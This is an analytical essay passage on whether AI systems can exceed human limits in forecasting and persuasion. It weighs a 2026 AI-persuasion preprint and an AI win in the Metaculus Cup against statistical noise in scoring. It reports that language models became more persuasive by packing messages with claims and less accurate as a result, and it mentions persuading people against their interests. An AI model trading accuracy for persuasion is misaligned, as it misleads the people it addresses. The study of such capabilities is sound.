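If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and has an average squared-error penalty of 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.22. That forecast is off by ten percentage points but scores less than 5% worse, because most of the penalty comes from chance. Chess has no element of chance, so better calculation could in principle remove all the error.

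The problem with this argument is that p depends on what the forecaster knows. A candidate with a 70% chance of winning according to the polls might have a 95% chance according to someone who has measured turnout better. If people overlook useful information, or fail to combine what they have, some of the error that looks irreducible can be reduced. The only way to find out is to see whether anyone forecasts better. In 2026, AI systems produced relevant results in both of the areas Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen.

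### Persuasion and forecasting in 2026

In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, released a preprint called *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional fundraising canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

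This is strong evidence against the general idea that skilled people had nearly reached the limit of persuasion. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about people acting against their own self-interest. Their essay had discussed an earlier experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, and they objected that people often give to charity willingly. The same objection applies to the donations in the new study. Persuading someone to support a good cause is different from persuading an employee to hand over a company's network password.

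People in an experiment have also agreed to take part, while a political campaign has to get voters' attention first, and its opponents respond. Both sides may have the same AI systems, in which case much of the advantage over human persuaders would cancel out.

A program can become more persuasive by using strategies people already know. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study with almost 77,000 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues found that language models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with facts and evidence, a tactic any debater would recognise. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The models' advantage may come mostly from producing so many relevant claims, on any subject, within seconds. If so, they beat experts with methods that people already use.

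The forecasting result is the first win by an AI system in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Entrants give probabilities for events in the news and can revise them during the season. Their scores depend on how well they do compared with others who answered the same questions. To win, a program has to forecast well across many subjects before the answers are known, so memorised facts are not enough.

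One win is good evidence that the best programs now belong among the best individual forecasters, but it can't show a large lead. Suppose one forecaster always says 70% and another always says 65% for events that each have a 70% chance of happening. Under squared-error scoring, the first does better by only 0.0025 per question on average. It would take more than 1,300 questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error, and a season has far fewer. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, but luck affects it similarly.

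Winning a ranking also differs somewhat from the test that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed, which was against teams of trained people with simple tools. A combined forecast from several strong entrants is usually harder to beat than any one entrant's. A program can reconsider every question each time the news changes, which most human entrants don't have time to do. This is a practical advantage, but part of it comes from updating more often rather than from seeing further ahead.

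Forecasting also tests only part of what a planner needs. Entrants in the Cup predict events that they mostly can't influence, whereas a campaign manager has to predict what would happen after each of several possible decisions. The manager later sees how voters responded to the decision taken, but never how they would have responded to the others. A program could be excellent at forecasting events without being equally good at predicting the effects of decisions.

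Even if people are close to the limit, a small advantage can still decide a long contest. A planner with a 52% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent bets at even stakes is almost certain to finish ahead, although its opponents would barely notice the difference in any single bet. It can do this without a brilliant or incomprehensible plan, but it needs many similar contests, and its opponents can see their losses add up and stop playing.
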